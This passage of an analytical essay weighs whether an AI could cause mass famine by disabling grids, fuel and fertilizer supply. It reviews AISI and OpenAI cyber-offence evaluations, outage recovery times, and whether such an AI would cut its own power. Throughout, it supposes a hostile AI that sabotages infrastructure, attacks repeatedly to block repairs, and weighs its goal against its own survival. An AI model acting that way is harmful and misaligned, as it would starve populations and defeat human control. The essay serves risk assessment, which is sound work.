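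GovAI also argues that an AI that let unskilled attackers black out much of the United States would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. This weakens the case for this route to catastrophe, because an AI able to stop farm inputs worldwide might have quicker ways to kill people, even if it did not need to use them.

### What tests of AI hacking have measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack simulated computer networks. One simulation involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other, called Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*).

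AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model completed the simulated corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed the industrial one. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network in the industrial simulation, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

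The simulated networks were small and had no defenders, the model started with access to them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says the results do not show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems, and its ranges still had no active defenders in its July tests. Completing a simulation also does not show how long a real plant would stay shut, or whether a model could shut down hundreds of plants at once.

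In other ways the tests may understate the danger. AISI limited the computation for each attempt and expects that models would do better with more. In February it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested improved faster than that. In July it found that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best ones, though it does not know whether they will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, the leading companies' safeguards would only delay attackers.

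OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

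The evidence OpenAI published for this decision comes from ordinary computing, and OpenAI does not mention tests on industrial systems. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside evaluator that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor. These results make it more plausible that an AI could get into many protected networks, but they provide little evidence about whether it could keep power stations or fertilizer plants from running.

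### How long outages last

The table compares two cyberattacks and a blackout that had no attacker.

| Event | Cause | Extent | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | Cyberattack | About 225,000 customers | Power back within 6 hours |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | Cyberattack on the company's computers, after which it shut the pipeline itself | Nearly half of the East Coast's fuel supply | Restarted after 5 days, normal service after about 8 |
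| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Uncontrolled rise in grid voltage | More than 50 million people | Transmission grid restored in about 16 hours |

Farmers can usually sow two or three weeks late with only some loss of yield, and none of these outages lasted that long. In Ukraine, engineers restored power by switching equipment by hand, although the control systems took much longer to repair. The Colonial Pipeline was physically undamaged. Spain and Portugal had mostly intact power stations and could draw on electricity from France and Morocco to restart their grids. If every grid failed together, operators would have to restart them from the few power stations that can start without outside electricity.

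Physical damage takes much longer to repair. After Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, crews needed about eleven months to reconnect the last customers, even with help from the US mainland. Large transformers, which connect power stations and cities to high-voltage lines, are especially slow to replace because factories build many of them to order. Moersdorf and colleagues put the production time at 12–24 months, which would include one or two spring sowings.

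That estimate is for factories that have power, materials and a normal number of orders. After worldwide damage, the wait could be much longer. But utilities keep some spares, can move transformers from less important sites, and can ration electricity on a weakened grid. It is also uncertain whether an AI could do such damage through computers alone. Cyberattacks have damaged machinery, including about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, but none is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer.

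An AI could also try to prolong a halt by attacking again after each repair. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) describes months-long AI campaigns as seemingly distant but possibly only years away. Governments may not be ready for such a campaign. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that the US government needs better coordination and leadership even for smaller attacks.

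Repair crews could disconnect equipment from computer networks and run it by hand, and unless the AI had robots or human helpers, it could do little to stop them. An ammonia plant is much harder to run by hand than a switch in a substation, however, and many companies no longer have enough staff who know how to operate equipment manually. Even so, the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz lasted for months because armed forces enforced it, which suggests that a long halt needs either lasting damage or continuing force.

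A commenter defending *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND report, argues that an AI that had already taken control of humanity would be in no hurry. It could withhold supplies for as long as it liked. This answers the objection about duration by assuming that people have already lost control, and such an AI would have little need to cause a famine.

### How much supply would have to return

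Farmers could prevent the worst losses even if supplies were below normal. At the rates estimated earlier, a year's fieldwork worldwide, plus a 500-kilometre truck journey for the grain that people eat, would take only about 4–6% of the diesel and similar fuels the world normally burns. To stop both, an AI would have to keep almost all of the fuel supply cut off, or keep the remaining fuel from reaching farms and grain stores.

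The last part of a cut in nitrogen also reduces yields the most, so repairing half of the world's fertilizer plants would prevent well over half of the long-term loss, provided farmers shared the fertilizer fairly evenly.

Stored grain and nitrogen left in the soil would give repair crews more time, so a halt that ended after one missed sowing season would be unlikely to exhaust the world's food. People in poor importing countries could starve much sooner.

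The best reply is that people can starve even when grain stores are full. If trucks, trains, water pumps and payment systems all stopped, large cities could run out of food within weeks, long before a poor harvest. North Korea's army also kept most of its fuel while farms went short, so even if a few percent of the normal fuel supply remained, it might not go to food. But then the failure of transport and government would be the immediate cause of death, and yield losses from missing fertilizer would mainly affect the survivors.

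### Would the AI cut off its own power?

An AI runs in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, so if it shut down the world's grids, it might shut itself down too. Data centres' backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most.

Some large data centres have their own gas-fired power plants, so an AI might keep running on those. But the plants need a steady supply of gas, and the workers who maintain the pipelines need food and power. The AI could instead spare the grid in a few regions, but those regions would keep their engineers and factories, which could make parts for everyone else, and people there could switch off the data centres if they discovered what was running in them.

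The AI might also not need to survive, if it valued its goal more than its own operation or expected the damage to last after it had stopped. This answers the self-harm objection for a single attack that destroys equipment, but not for a campaign against repairs, because an AI without power could not keep attacking. The objection is therefore stronger against a halt lasting years than against a sudden worldwide blackout.

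### Millions of separate tractors and pumps

No single command could stop all the world's tractors and diesel pumps, because they have separate engines and fuel tanks, and many of the older ones have no internet connection. Newer tractors do receive software from their manufacturers, so a bad update could disable many of them on large farms, though it wouldn't affect an old tractor in Punjab. RAND warns of a similar weakness in robots, millions of which could be put under a hostile AI's control by a software update.

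However, separate machines often depend on the same supplies, so an AI that could stop their fuel and power would not have to disable the machines themselves. It would then have to keep nearly all of the supply cut off, since even a small share of normal diesel production would let many farmers sow and harvest.

Local power generation reduces this dependence. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argues that with solar panels and batteries spread across the United States, an adversary would have to disrupt far more targets to cause a blackout. But companies increasingly control many of these systems together, with help from AI, so an attacker who got into one company's network might reach thousands of them. Stand-alone solar pumps with no network connection would avoid this weakness.
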